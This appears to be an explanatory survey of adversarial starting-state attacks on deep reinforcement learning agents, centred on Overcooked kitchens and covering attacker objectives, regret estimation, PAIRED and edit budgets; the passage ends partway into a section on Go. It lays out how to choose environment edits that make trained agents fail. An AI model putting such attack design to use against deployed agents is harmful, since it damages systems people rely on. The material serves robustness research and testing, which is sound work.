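# Adversarial starting states against deep reinforcement learning agents in discrete environments

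## Starting states and how attacks on them differ from other attacks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns behaviour that brings more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. An adversarial starting state is an arrangement of the environment that an attacker sets up before the agent's first move, and from which a trained agent receives far less reward than usual.

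*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from a public demo of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a human plays alongside agents. When the human player put plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, even in the simplest kitchen, although they could still carry out every step of making another soup. Some stood still in a corner, and others repeatedly put an onion on a counter and picked it up again.

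In that demo, the human moved the plates in the middle of a game. An attacker could instead move them before the game starts and not intervene again. Wang and Liu (2025) formalized this kind of attack against Overcooked agents in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. Placing a few well-chosen objects lowered the agents' scores in every kitchen tested.

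### The kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, to study how agents cooperate with people. Two chefs move around a small grid of floor cells, counters, pots, dispensers and a serving area. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, transfer it to a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns 20 points, which both chefs receive. Nothing else earns points, so a return of 300 means the chefs delivered fifteen soups.

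Each chef has six actions: move up, down, left or right, wait, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing. For example, a chef who is holding an onion and facing a counter puts the onion down. The dispensers never run out of onions or dishes. Smaller details vary between implementations. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) uses one in which a pot starts cooking automatically when the third onion goes in, and two chefs who try to enter the same cell both stay where they are.

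Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that pose different difficulties. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, while Forced Coordination separates the chefs so that neither can serve a soup alone. Researchers still use these kitchens, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores on all five. Wang and Liu use six layouts and let one agent control both chefs, which makes the game an ordinary single-agent problem. Their standard game starts with bare counters. They chose Overcooked because it involves handling objects, which they find mainstream test beds may not explicitly include.

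### Policies, values and returns

A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical description of such a task. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, write it with six parts, (S, A, R, T, p, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is a full description of the situation: where the chefs stand, what they hold, what lies on each counter and in each pot.
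- A is the set of actions.
- R gives the reward for taking an action in a state.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- p is the probability distribution from which the starting state comes. In standard Overcooked it is a single kitchen with empty counters.
- γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A starting-state attack replaces p and leaves the other five parts alone.

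An *episode* is one run from a starting state to the end, such as one timed game. The *return* is the total reward from an episode, usually averaged over many episodes; theoretical work often discounts it with γ. A *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The *value function* of a policy gives the return to expect when the policy takes over in state s:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ = s ],

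where rₜ is the reward at step t. Put in these terms, the attacker wants a starting state to which the agent's own policy gives a low value.

In deep reinforcement learning, a *policy network* takes a state and outputs action probabilities. Many methods also train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value function. Wang and Liu trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO plays a batch of episodes with the current policy, uses the critic to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions more probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any action's probability too far from its old value in one update. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular on-policy algorithms. These algorithms learn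 from play by the current policy, so an agent gets no practice in states its policy has stopped visiting.

### A thin slice of the state space

Suppose every training game starts from the same bare kitchen. Early in training, the agent plays badly and leaves objects in odd places. As it improves, its games become more alike. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that an agent that stops exploring ends up training only on the states along its best trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

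In their toy example, an agent must reach the centre of a cross from one of four arms, each with its own background colour. Along the best trajectories, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, so the agent can learn "on this colour, go left" without learning to use its position. If the agent trains on every state it could reach, the correlation disappears. A kitchen agent could learn a similarly accidental rule about empty counters, which would not be detectable from its ordinary scores.

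*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three kinds. On-policy states are those the agent reaches with more than some tiny probability when it follows its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach. The rest are unreachable. The paper's example comes from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which a player earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time. The researchers filled in one segment in a trained agent's usual starting position, without searching for a damaging one. The agent was then at least as close to finishing the level as before, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

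The agent could never have encountered the altered Amidar start in training. Wang and Liu restrict their attacker more, allowing only altered kitchens that ordinary play from the standard start can produce. Their agents could have encountered these kitchens in training, which makes the failures harder to excuse.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, noticed that agents playing Overcooked may fail when irrelevant dishes sit on counters. They suspected poor coverage, guessing that a policy with a good strategy has no incentive to explore anything else. They wrote tests by hand, including kitchens with an unlikely number of objects on the counters. No deep reinforcement learning agent scored above 65% on the whole suite. A planner with hand-written rules scored 86% on the tests of unusual states, so those states were mostly manageable.

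Gessler and colleagues tested the coverage explanation more directly. They trained ten agents that differed only in their random seeds, then paired each with the others. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with the partner they had trained with and 59 with a stranger. The researchers then recorded games between agents that had not trained together, kept every tenth state, and repeated the training with one change, which was to start each episode from one of those states. No agent trained with a stranger, and the number of training steps stayed the same. The average score with strangers rose to 140.

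The new starting states closed 53 points of a 61-point gap in the Forced Coordination kitchen but only 47 of 118 in Coordination Ring, although scores with unfamiliar partners there still doubled. Because the extra states came from games among the same group of agents, the result is good evidence that lack of practice caused much of the failure, but weaker evidence that the retrained agents would cope with a starting state an attacker chose to hurt them.

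### Five other attacks

Most research on attacking these agents leaves the starting state alone.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False observations | What the agent sees, while the true state stays the same | During the episode, often at every step | The agent's live input; in many versions its network too |
| Altered actions | The agent's action, before it takes effect | During the episode | The agent's live output |
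| Altered dynamics | The rule that produces the next state | During the episode | The simulator or the physical surroundings, while the agent acts |
| Poisoned training | Training samples or rewards | During training, with a trigger later | The training process, then the agent's input |
| Adversarial opponent | The true state, through ordinary moves | At every step | A place in the shared environment |
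| Adversarial starting state | The true state | Once, before the first step | The environment before the agent starts; in some versions the network too |

Attacks that falsify observations have received the most attention. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that altered inputs could disrupt agents playing four Atari games. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the attack its standard form. The true state is s, the agent sees ν(s) and picks an action from π(a|ν(s)), and the environment transitions from s. The paper's example is a car that drives into a wall because its GPS reading is wrong. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses this set-up.

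The term "state perturbation" is misleading, because papers on observation attacks use it even though their attacks never change the environment's state. Wang and Liu's "environmental state perturbation" does change the state, so the onion is actually on the counter when the agent sees it there.

Whether an attack changes the state itself or only the agent's observation of it affects which defences make sense. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best defences built on diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise from data) can weaken false-observation attacks even when the attacker is allowed to make large changes. But if the kitchen really has been rearranged, the agent already observes the true state, so a defence that recovers it would not help. Unlike a false observation, a real change may also make the task harder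 for any agent, so a low return alone does not prove that the agent is at fault.

Attacks on actions interfere after the agent has chosen what to do. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) notes that in engineering systems an agent's actions drive physical actuators, which someone could tamper with. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates altered dynamics with a self-driving car that changes lanes while an attacker alters the speed of the traffic around it. The survey also covers attackers who move the surrounding cars between decisions, so that the self-driving car has full knowledge of its new situation when it next decides. A starting-state attack is close to making one such change before the agent's first decision.

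Poisoning happens earlier, during training. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes agents that learn a hidden behaviour from tampered training data and act normally until a trigger makes them misbehave. A plate that starts on the wrong counter can work somewhat like such a trigger, except that nobody planted the weakness.

An adversarial opponent is probably the most similar attack, since it also changes the environment itself and leaves the victim's observations accurate. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports a simulated robot contest in which the victim must get past an opponent to a finish line. An opponent that never stood up won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal one. Unlike an attacker who only sets out a few objects before the episode starts, an opponent acts throughout the episode and can make a cooperative game unwinnable. Knott and colleagues observe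 that a hostile partner in Overcooked could simply stand at the delivery point, which guarantees a score of zero and reveals nothing about the agent.

Wang and Liu present their attack as more practical than altering observations, which requires access to the agent in real time. That is fair, but their method requires a copy of the agent's network. Someone who can change the starting state, for example by placing a few onions in a kitchen, will not usually have one.

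### Two meanings of "no gradient available"

Many attacks on neural networks use gradients. The attacker picks a measure of harm, computes how it changes with each number in the network's input, and shifts all those numbers slightly in the direction that increases the harm. Schott and colleagues give the simplest version as x′ = x + η, where the small change η is proportional to the gradient of the harm with respect to the input x. Papers often describe this method as unavailable, which can mean either of two things.

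In the black-box case, the attacker cannot read the network and has to get the missing information some other way. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* found that inputs designed against one policy also disrupt others trained for the same task, so an attacker can compute gradients on a substitute policy. The attacker can also learn from the agent's behaviour. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trains a black-box attacker that alters the agent's actions. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs no internal signals because it learns rewards for an adversary through repeated interaction.

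The other meaning is that the attacker can read the network and compute the gradient, but cannot make the small change it indicates. Overcooked presents each kitchen to the agent as 26 numbers per grid cell. Following the gradient might mean raising one of these numbers by 0.03, but the attacker can only add a whole onion or leave the counter bare. Wang and Liu face this problem and note that gradient-based optimisation may not apply when states are discrete.

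An attacker who cannot read the network needs another source of information about which changes hurt the agent's performance. If the state is discrete, the attacker needs another way to move from one candidate to the next, but can still use the gradient to guess which whole objects are worth trying. For example, Wang and Liu use the gradient to score possible placements and then choose among those the game allows. A black-box attacker in Overcooked would face both problems.

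## The attacker's objective

Wang and Liu split the state into two parts. In the kitchen, the agent part sᵃ covers the chefs themselves, and the environment part sᵉ covers the things around them, such as counters and pots. The attacker leaves the chefs alone and picks a new environment part, ŝᵉ₀, for the start of the game:

minimise V^π(sᵃ₀, ŝᵉ₀) over ŝᵉ₀ in Ŝᵉ, subject to D(sᵉ₀, ŝᵉ₀) ≤ ε.

V^π is the agent's expected undiscounted return from that start. Ŝᵉ contains the environment states that the rules of the attack allow, and ε is the edit budget. D is a "semantic" distance, the smallest number of unit edits that turns the standard kitchen into the altered one. A unit edit puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or any number of onions into an empty pot. Wang and Liu set the budget at three. Most attacks on observations limit how much the numbers in the agent's input may change, whereas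 this budget limits how many edits a saboteur would have to make to the kitchen.

The defender wants a policy that does well even from the worst start the attacker can find:

maximise over π the minimum over ŝᵉ₀ of V^π(sᵃ₀, ŝᵉ₀), under the same restrictions.

The defender first commits to one policy, and the attacker then picks the start that gives that policy its lowest return. Wang and Liu state this max-min problem, but the last stage of their defence solves an easier problem, which is to maximise the average return over a mix of ordinary and altered starts.

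A policy with a high average score can still fail completely in some environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gives an example with five environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them. Each of the others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, for an average of 80. Training on the average therefore favours a policy that fails completely in one environment, and an attacker would choose that environment.

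### Budgets, prices and failure rates

Instead of a hard budget, the attacker can pay for each edit. Panda and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs*, use this version with the usual roles reversed: a defender changes the starting state to hinder an intruder who is planning a series of steps. The defender minimises

V(x′₀) + Σᵢ cᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where V(x′₀) is the intruder's return from the new start, each xᵢ is a yes-or-no feature of the original start, and cᵢ is the cost of changing it. An infinite cost marks a feature that the defender cannot change.

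An attacker may choose different starting states under a limit on the number of edits than under a penalty for each edit. Suppose the lowest return the attacker can force is 300 with no edits, 240 with one, 150 with two and 140 with three. With a limit of three edits, the attacker makes all three. With a penalty of 20 points per edit, the attacker minimizes the return plus the penalties. These totals are 300, 260, 190 and 200, so the attacker makes only two edits.

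A fixed penalty per edit cannot always reproduce the effect of a budget that limits the number of edits. Suppose objects do most of their harm in pairs, so that the lowest possible return is 300 with no edits, 290 with one and 150 with two. An attacker with a budget of one edit would make that edit and reduce the return to 290. No penalty leads to the same choice, because it would have to be below 10 for the first edit to be worth making and above 140 for the second not to be.

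The attacker also has to decide what counts as damage. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a simulated car hitting a wall or a simulated humanoid falling over. They write it as

f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

where x is the starting condition, Z collects all the randomness in the agent and the environment, and c equals 1 when the episode ends in failure. If the attacker knew f, the quickest way to produce a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the one start where f is highest. In practice Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict it.

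Two altered kitchens illustrate how this differs from minimising return. In the first, the agent always delivers five soups and scores 100 points. In the second, it delivers fifteen soups in 60% of games and none in the rest, for an average of 180 points. An attacker who wants games with no soup prefers the second kitchen, even though the first has the lower average return.

The two objectives agree when an episode has only two possible scores, one for success and a lower one for failure. They also nearly agree when the damage is extreme. For example, a soup earns 20 points, so an average of 1 point per game means that at most one game in twenty included a delivery.

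Failure probability makes most sense as an objective when a single failure outweighs everything else. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for whom one accident cancels the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A reward function with a penalty that large would bring the two objectives closer, but a ruined game of Overcooked earns nothing rather than a penalty.

### Splitting the damage

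To separate the effect of a harder kitchen from that of a confused agent, let V*(s) be the best return that any policy could achieve from start s. The agent's regret is the gap between that and its own return:

Regret(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s).

The agent's return is therefore V*(s) − Regret(s). Writing this out for the standard start s₀ and the altered start ŝ₀, and subtracting, gives

V^π(s₀) − V^π(ŝ₀) = [V*(s₀) − V*(ŝ₀)] + [Regret(ŝ₀) − Regret(s₀)].

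The fall in return equals the fall in the best achievable return plus the rise in regret. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three altered kitchens, each of which lowers the agent's return by 200 points.

| Start | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret | Fall in best achievable return | Rise in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard kitchen | 340 | 300 | 40 | | |
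| Nearest pot walled off | 120 | 100 | 20 | 220 | −20 |
| Dishes on two counters | 340 | 100 | 240 | 0 | 200 |
| Two onions already in the pot | 360 | 100 | 260 | −20 | 220 |

With the pot walled off, the agent is closer to the best possible play than before, though Wang and Liu's rules do not allow this edit. The dishes do not change how easy the task is, so the agent's play accounts for the entire drop in return. The onions in the pot make the task easier because the chefs have less to carry, so regret rises by more than the return falls.

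Someone testing the agent needs to separate the reward lost to the agent's mistakes (its regret) from the reward lost because the kitchen is harder, since retraining can reduce only the regret. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from making soup can ignore this distinction.

Wang and Liu clearly have in mind attacks that work by confusing the agent. They assume that in a successful attack the altered environment never drifts back towards the ordinary one, and they infer from this that the edits do not directly hinder the agent. This does not follow in general, because an obstacle that blocked both chefs for the whole game would satisfy the assumption just as well as a harmless dish.

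Their scores nevertheless give a useful lower bound on regret. In a kitchen called Cross, they tested agents on starts with randomly placed objects. Agents that had trained with a varied pool of partners and then trained further in the ordinary kitchen averaged 75.8 points. Agents trained with Wang and Liu's defence averaged 333.8 on random starts from the same permitted set, so high scores were evidently still possible from most of those starts. The best achievable return is at least as high as the defended agents' return, so the undefended agents' average regret was at least about 258 points, allowing for sampling error.

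### An opponent that replans

Panda and Vorobeychik's intruder, by contrast, sees the altered start and responds with an optimal policy. That policy specifies the best action in every state, so it stays the same whichever edit the defender makes. Panda and Vorobeychik can therefore estimate each state's value once, then search for a low-value start that requires little change.

The intruder's regret is zero before and after the edit, so the second bracket in the equation is zero. The edit can therefore do damage only by lowering the best achievable return. Clutter that leaves that return unchanged would not hurt the intruder's performance.

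A trained Overcooked agent has an action for every kitchen, but not always a good one. It does not work out a better one when the game starts, so its regret can rise. Three onions in the starting kitchen could ruin this agent's score without changing a perfect planner's.

### Why low return can be a bad target

An attacker that minimises the agent's return will choose impossible tasks if the rules of the attack allow them. Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this with mazes. They trained one network, the adversary, to place the walls, the goal and the starting position, and another to find the goal. When they rewarded the adversary for low scores, it could maximise its reward by walling off the goal. No agent can score in such a maze, so a low score there is not evidence of a weakness in the agent.

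They saw the same problem with a simulated one-legged hopper. The adversary pushed on the hopper's joints, and the researchers gradually raised its strength to match the hopper's. At full strength, an adversary rewarded for lowering the hopper's score drove the hopper's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

An attacker that maximizes regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's return, has no incentive to choose unsolvable starting states. In a maze with a sealed goal, both returns are zero, so the regret is also zero. Regret is higher in a solvable maze where the agent gets lost.

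Impossible or nearly impossible starts also distort the defender's max-min problem. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while a second scores 100 in the first environment and −1 in the second. A max-min defender picks the first policy, giving up 100 points in one environment to avoid losing one point in the other. The worst regret is 100 for the first policy and only 1 for the second, so a defender who minimises the worst regret sensibly picks the second.

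High regret does not always mean that training could fix the agent. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have their goals on opposite sides. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that cannot tell the mazes apart averages 0 across the pair. The best achievable return in each is 1, so the agent's average regret stays at 1 however long it trains. Ordinary mazes in the paper's example have a regret of at most 0.9, so a method that seeks out the highest regret would keep returning to the T-mazes. Wang and Liu's agents receive a complete description of the kitchen, so different kitchens never look the same to them.

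### Estimating regret with a second agent

To calculate regret exactly, the attacker needs the best achievable return from every start under consideration, which is rarely available. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, *Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design* (PAIRED), trains three networks together. The adversary builds an environment. The protagonist, which is the agent the researchers care about, plays several episodes in it, and so does the antagonist. The estimate is

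Regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

The adversary earns more reward in environments where the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. Faster solutions also earn more, so the adversary is rewarded for choosing the easiest maze that defeats the protagonist. As the protagonist improves, the mazes have to become harder. After this training, protagonists solved a difficult hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a score-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes.

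Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist have jointly found their best response. They note that training several agents together may never converge.

The method's obvious weakness is its dependence on the antagonist. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimate is zero whether the goal is sealed off or merely hard to find. Dennis and colleagues worried that an antagonist might stop improving, so they tried replacing it with the best performer from a group of agents, but this worked less well than the original method.

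Using the antagonist's best run reduced noise in experiments, but it can also overestimate regret. Suppose reaching the goal depends on a coin toss that no policy can influence. Both agents then succeed half the time, so the true regret is zero. But an antagonist that plays five episodes will succeed at least once with probability 31/32, so the estimated regret averages about 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47. This problem disappears if the environment has no randomness, because any return the antagonist reaches once is then achievable every time.

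PAIRED also did poorly in a recent comparison. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen ways of choosing terrain. On moderately difficult random terrain, the Go1 robot succeeded 28.9% of the time after PAIRED training, 34.9% after training on uniformly random terrain, and 64.0% with the best method. The regret estimate was probably not the only cause, because on the Go2 robot, a variant that used the same estimate but made new terrain by editing easy examples raised success from 11.3% to 26.3%.

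### From training to attack

PAIRED is a method for unsupervised environment design, the automatic selection of training environments. Work in this field, such as *TRACED* (2025) and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), still starts from the same definition of regret. Both papers approximate regret because the optimal policy is unknown. Many of these approximations don't use a second agent, so they need less compute but are less suitable for attacking an agent that has finished training.

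Maximum Monte Carlo, a common way to estimate regret, replaces the best achievable return with the highest return the agent has ever reached in that environment. If the agent has never delivered a soup from some start, that highest return is zero. Provided the critic expects no reward, the estimated regret is then close to zero too, so the attacker would overlook a start from which the agent has always failed.

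In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested this measure and another common one on 2,500 robot-navigation environments, grouped by how often the agent succeeded. They concluded that such estimates track the agent's success rate rather than its regret. Exact regret worked well in the simpler settings where they could calculate it, so they attributed the problem to the approximations, not the theory. They proposed selecting environments by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails.

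Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, estimate regret from within a single episode. At each step, they add the reward so far to the critic's estimate of future reward. If the critic is accurate and the environment is deterministic, the highest of these totals was achievable from the start, so subtracting the agent's expected return from it gives a lower bound on regret. Critics can overestimate returns in impossible environments, so they give a score of zero to any environment the agent has never solved.

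That is a reasonable safeguard in training, where an agent learns little from a task it always fails. In an attack, it would discard every kitchen in which the agent never delivers a soup, and those may be the best ones for the attacker. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that regret often selects environments beyond the agent's current ability to learn. It scores an environment by how much training on it changes the agent's network, a measure even further removed from damage.

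For an agent that no longer learns, a better approach is to compare it with other agents from the same start. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, did this with TiZero, a football-playing system that had trained for 45 days. They varied the starting positions of the players and the ball, and compared TiZero with 48 earlier versions of itself and three simple built-in bots. If one of these agents did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself, the difference was a lower bound on regret. The agent only had to be better from that particular start. Agents weaker than TiZero overall outperformed it from a variety of positions, and in some of these TiZero scored own goals.

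Each estimate averaged four repetitions of a game with random outcomes. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates will keep some that are high only by chance, so a tester should replay the selected starts before trusting them.

In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) train the comparison agent on the tested agent's own episodes, which they record while searching for safety failures. They then report any start from which the comparison agent earns a higher return. Across five control tasks, they found an average of 2,518 such starts per task. The count includes even tiny differences in return, so it is a poor measure of how severe the problems were. They also suggest that an agent is close to optimal if the comparison agent cannot beat it. That claim is too strong, because a comparison agent trained only on the tested agent's episodes may share its blind spots.

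A tester does not always need a second agent. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool for reinforcement learning, includes a check that reports a bug when an agent solves a task but fails an easier version of it. The check found more than 100 cases in which an agent that balances a pole on a cart succeeded with a tilted pole but failed when the pole started closer to upright.

The same reasoning gives a bound on regret in the kitchen. If ŝ is easier than s, its best achievable return is at least as high as V*(s), which in turn is at least as high as the agent's own return from s. Therefore

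Regret(ŝ) ≥ V^π(s) − V^π(ŝ).

Starting a cooking game with two onions already in the pot makes the task easier, so the best possible return is at least what the agent earned from the normal start. If the agent's return falls from 300 to 100, its regret in the altered kitchen is therefore at least 200, and the tester doesn't need to know the best possible return. Adding a dish to a counter could help or hurt, since it might save one chef a walk or take up the space where the other was going to pass an onion. In that case the tester still needs another policy for comparison, such as the hand-written planner that Knott and colleagues found could handle most of their unusual kitchens.

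## Which starting states the attacker may choose

How bad the worst start can be depends on which starts the attacker may choose. With no restrictions, the attacker could wall the chefs in, so the permitted set needs a limit.

### Why numerical distance fails

Attacks on observations usually come with a limit on numerical distance. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the false observation s̃ has to stay within ε of the true state s, and the usual measure is the largest change in any single number:

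maxᵢ |s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε.

This suits images because a person sees the same picture when every pixel shifts slightly, so a small ε means roughly "no visible difference".

A limit on the largest change to any single input value does not suit a kitchen environment. Suppose the agent's input records an onion on a counter by changing a 0 to a 1. Adding one onion then puts the kitchen at distance 1 from the standard one, and so does adding an onion to every counter. A limit below 1 forbids every placement, while a limit of 1 allows any number of objects on the counters. As a comparison for their own defence, Wang and Liu trained some agents with RADIAL, an existing method, against changes of up to 1/255. This is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and is too small to represent adding an onion.

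Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest would at least distinguish a change of one onion from a change of ten. But the distance would still depend on how a programmer chose to encode the kitchen. If the encoding used two numbers for a dish and one for an onion, a dish would count as a larger change than an onion for a reason unrelated to cooking.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, describe a further difficulty with programs that play the board game Go. The network in AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, receives 17 grids of zeros and ones, most of which show where the stones were in the latest eight positions. Stones usually stay on the board from one move to the next, so the grids are nearly copies of one another. Changing one number in one grid gives an input that is numerically very close to a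 real position but may correspond to no possible game.

For discrete states, the natural replacement is to count steps. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* does this in a small grid world, where the attacker can report a false state to the agent only if it is within one step of the true state.

### Counting unit edits

Wang and Liu measure semantic distance by counting unit edits to the kitchen. Each edit puts either an onion or a dish on an empty counter that a chef can reach, or any number of onions in an empty pot. Moving and removing objects are excluded only because the standard kitchen has nothing on its counters.

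Which edits are allowed matters as much as the edit budget. Putting three onions in a pot counts as one edit, while putting three onions on three counters counts as three, although a chef would need three trips for either. If the game began with a dish on a counter, someone would have to decide whether moving it to the next counter is one edit or two (a removal and a placement). Because every edit adds something, no sequence of edits can turn a cluttered kitchen back into a bare one, so the distance is defined in only one direction.

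A small number of edits also does not guarantee a small change in meaning. Lan and colleagues give an example from attacks on text classifiers, in which "This movie had terrible acting" becomes "This movie had awful acting". Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" would also change only one word, but it would reverse the meaning. Attacks on text therefore often allow only synonyms, and an attack that edits a kitchen environment also needs a rule beyond a limit on the number of edits.

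### How many kitchens three edits allow

A hypothetical kitchen with 12 free counters and two empty pots has 30 possible unit edits. Each counter can receive an onion or a dish, which makes 24, and each pot can receive one, two or three onions, which makes six more.

With two edits at different places, the attacker can choose:

- two counters: 66 pairs × 2 × 2 = 264 kitchens;
- one counter and one pot: 24 × 6 = 144;
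- both pots: 3 × 3 = 9.

Two edits give 417 altered kitchens. Three edits give 3,560: 1,760 with objects on three counters, 1,584 with objects on two counters and one pot changed, and 216 with an object on one counter and both pots changed. Including the 30 kitchens with one edit, a budget of three allows 30 + 417 + 3,560 = 4,007 altered kitchens.

Wang and Liu play 100 games of 800 steps from each start they evaluate, or 80,000 steps in total. The table applies this to the invented kitchen.

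| Edit budget | Altered kitchens | Steps to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.4 million |
| 2 | 447 | 36 million |
| 3 | 4,007 | 321 million |
| 4 | 24,863 | 1,989 million |

Wang and Liu rule out exhaustive search because testing every kitchen within a budget of three would take about 32 times as many steps as their agents' original training, which took 10 million. They play full games only from the ten starts that their attack selects for each agent, which takes 800,000 steps.

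The comparison somewhat overstates the computation an exhaustive search needs, because playing a game involves no network updates and a tester could drop most kitchens after a few games. For one agent in one small kitchen, 321 million steps is a lot of computation but may still be feasible. But the number grows quickly. Allowing a fourth edit multiplies it by about six, and so does doubling the free counters to 24 while still allowing only three edits.

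### Legal, reachable, solvable, equally difficult

A rule about which starts are fair can mean any of four things, and papers don't always separate them.

A state is *legal* if the rules of the environment let it exist. Two onions on one Overcooked counter would not be legal. It is *reachable* if some sequence of ordinary actions leads to it from the standard start, however unlikely that sequence is. It is *solvable* if some policy can still do the task from there, which in Overcooked means delivering soup. And it is *equivalent in difficulty* if the best achievable return is about the same as from the standard start:

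|V*(ŝ₀) − V*(s₀)| ≤ η,

for some small tolerance η.

Every reachable state is legal, and a start that is as easy as a solvable one is also solvable. Otherwise, the tests are largely independent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out. The resulting state is reachable but may be unsolvable. A state with an onion in a kitchen corner that neither chef can face is unreachable, because no chef could have put the onion there, but the onion makes the task no harder.

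Wang and Liu require that ordinary play be able to produce the starting state, because a saboteur could then realistically produce it too, and it will not look strange. The unit edits more or less guarantee this, since chefs can put onions and dishes on any counter within their reach and then walk back to where they began. A possible exception occurs in versions of Overcooked where a pot starts cooking at the third onion. The soup cooks while the chef walks back, so a start with three uncooked onions and both chefs in their usual places may be unreachable.

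A reachable starting state may never have occurred in the agent's training, so the agent may not have had a fair chance to learn to handle it. A kitchen with dishes on three particular counters could be such a state. Wang and Liu's attack favours these kitchens by discarding edits that resemble what the agent often sees.

The kitchens are very probably solvable after three such edits, because a chef can carry a stray onion to a pot, use a stray dish for the next soup, and add onions to a pot that already contains one or two.

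It is less clear whether the altered kitchens are as difficult as the standard one. In the Matrix layout, even agents trained with a varied pool of partners and then with Wang and Liu's defence averaged 178.6 points from random altered starts, compared with 351.8 from the standard start. The clutter may have got in the agents' way, or it may still have confused them. Wang and Liu do not report the best achievable return from the altered starts, so we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from a harder kitchen and how much is the agents' regret.

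Two studies of other agents used different rules. Lan and colleagues added stones to Go boards, but only stones that would make no difference to a good player. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) moved the objects around robots so that an ordinary action would become dangerous.

| Study | Legal | Reachable | Solvable | Equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liu | Yes | Required | Very likely, but not tested | Not tested |
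| Lan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through legal but pointless moves | Required when the target is the program's choice of move | Required, in the judgement of a stronger program |
| Liu and colleagues | Physically possible and stable | Not required of the robot, since the attacker moves the objects | Required in principle; a check reported only for two extra tasks | Not required; raters compared appearance |

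### Meaningless stones on a Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. Players can continue from any legal position, so a mid-game board can serve as a starting state. Lan and colleagues altered such boards to find ones where strong programs made mistakes that a beginner could see.

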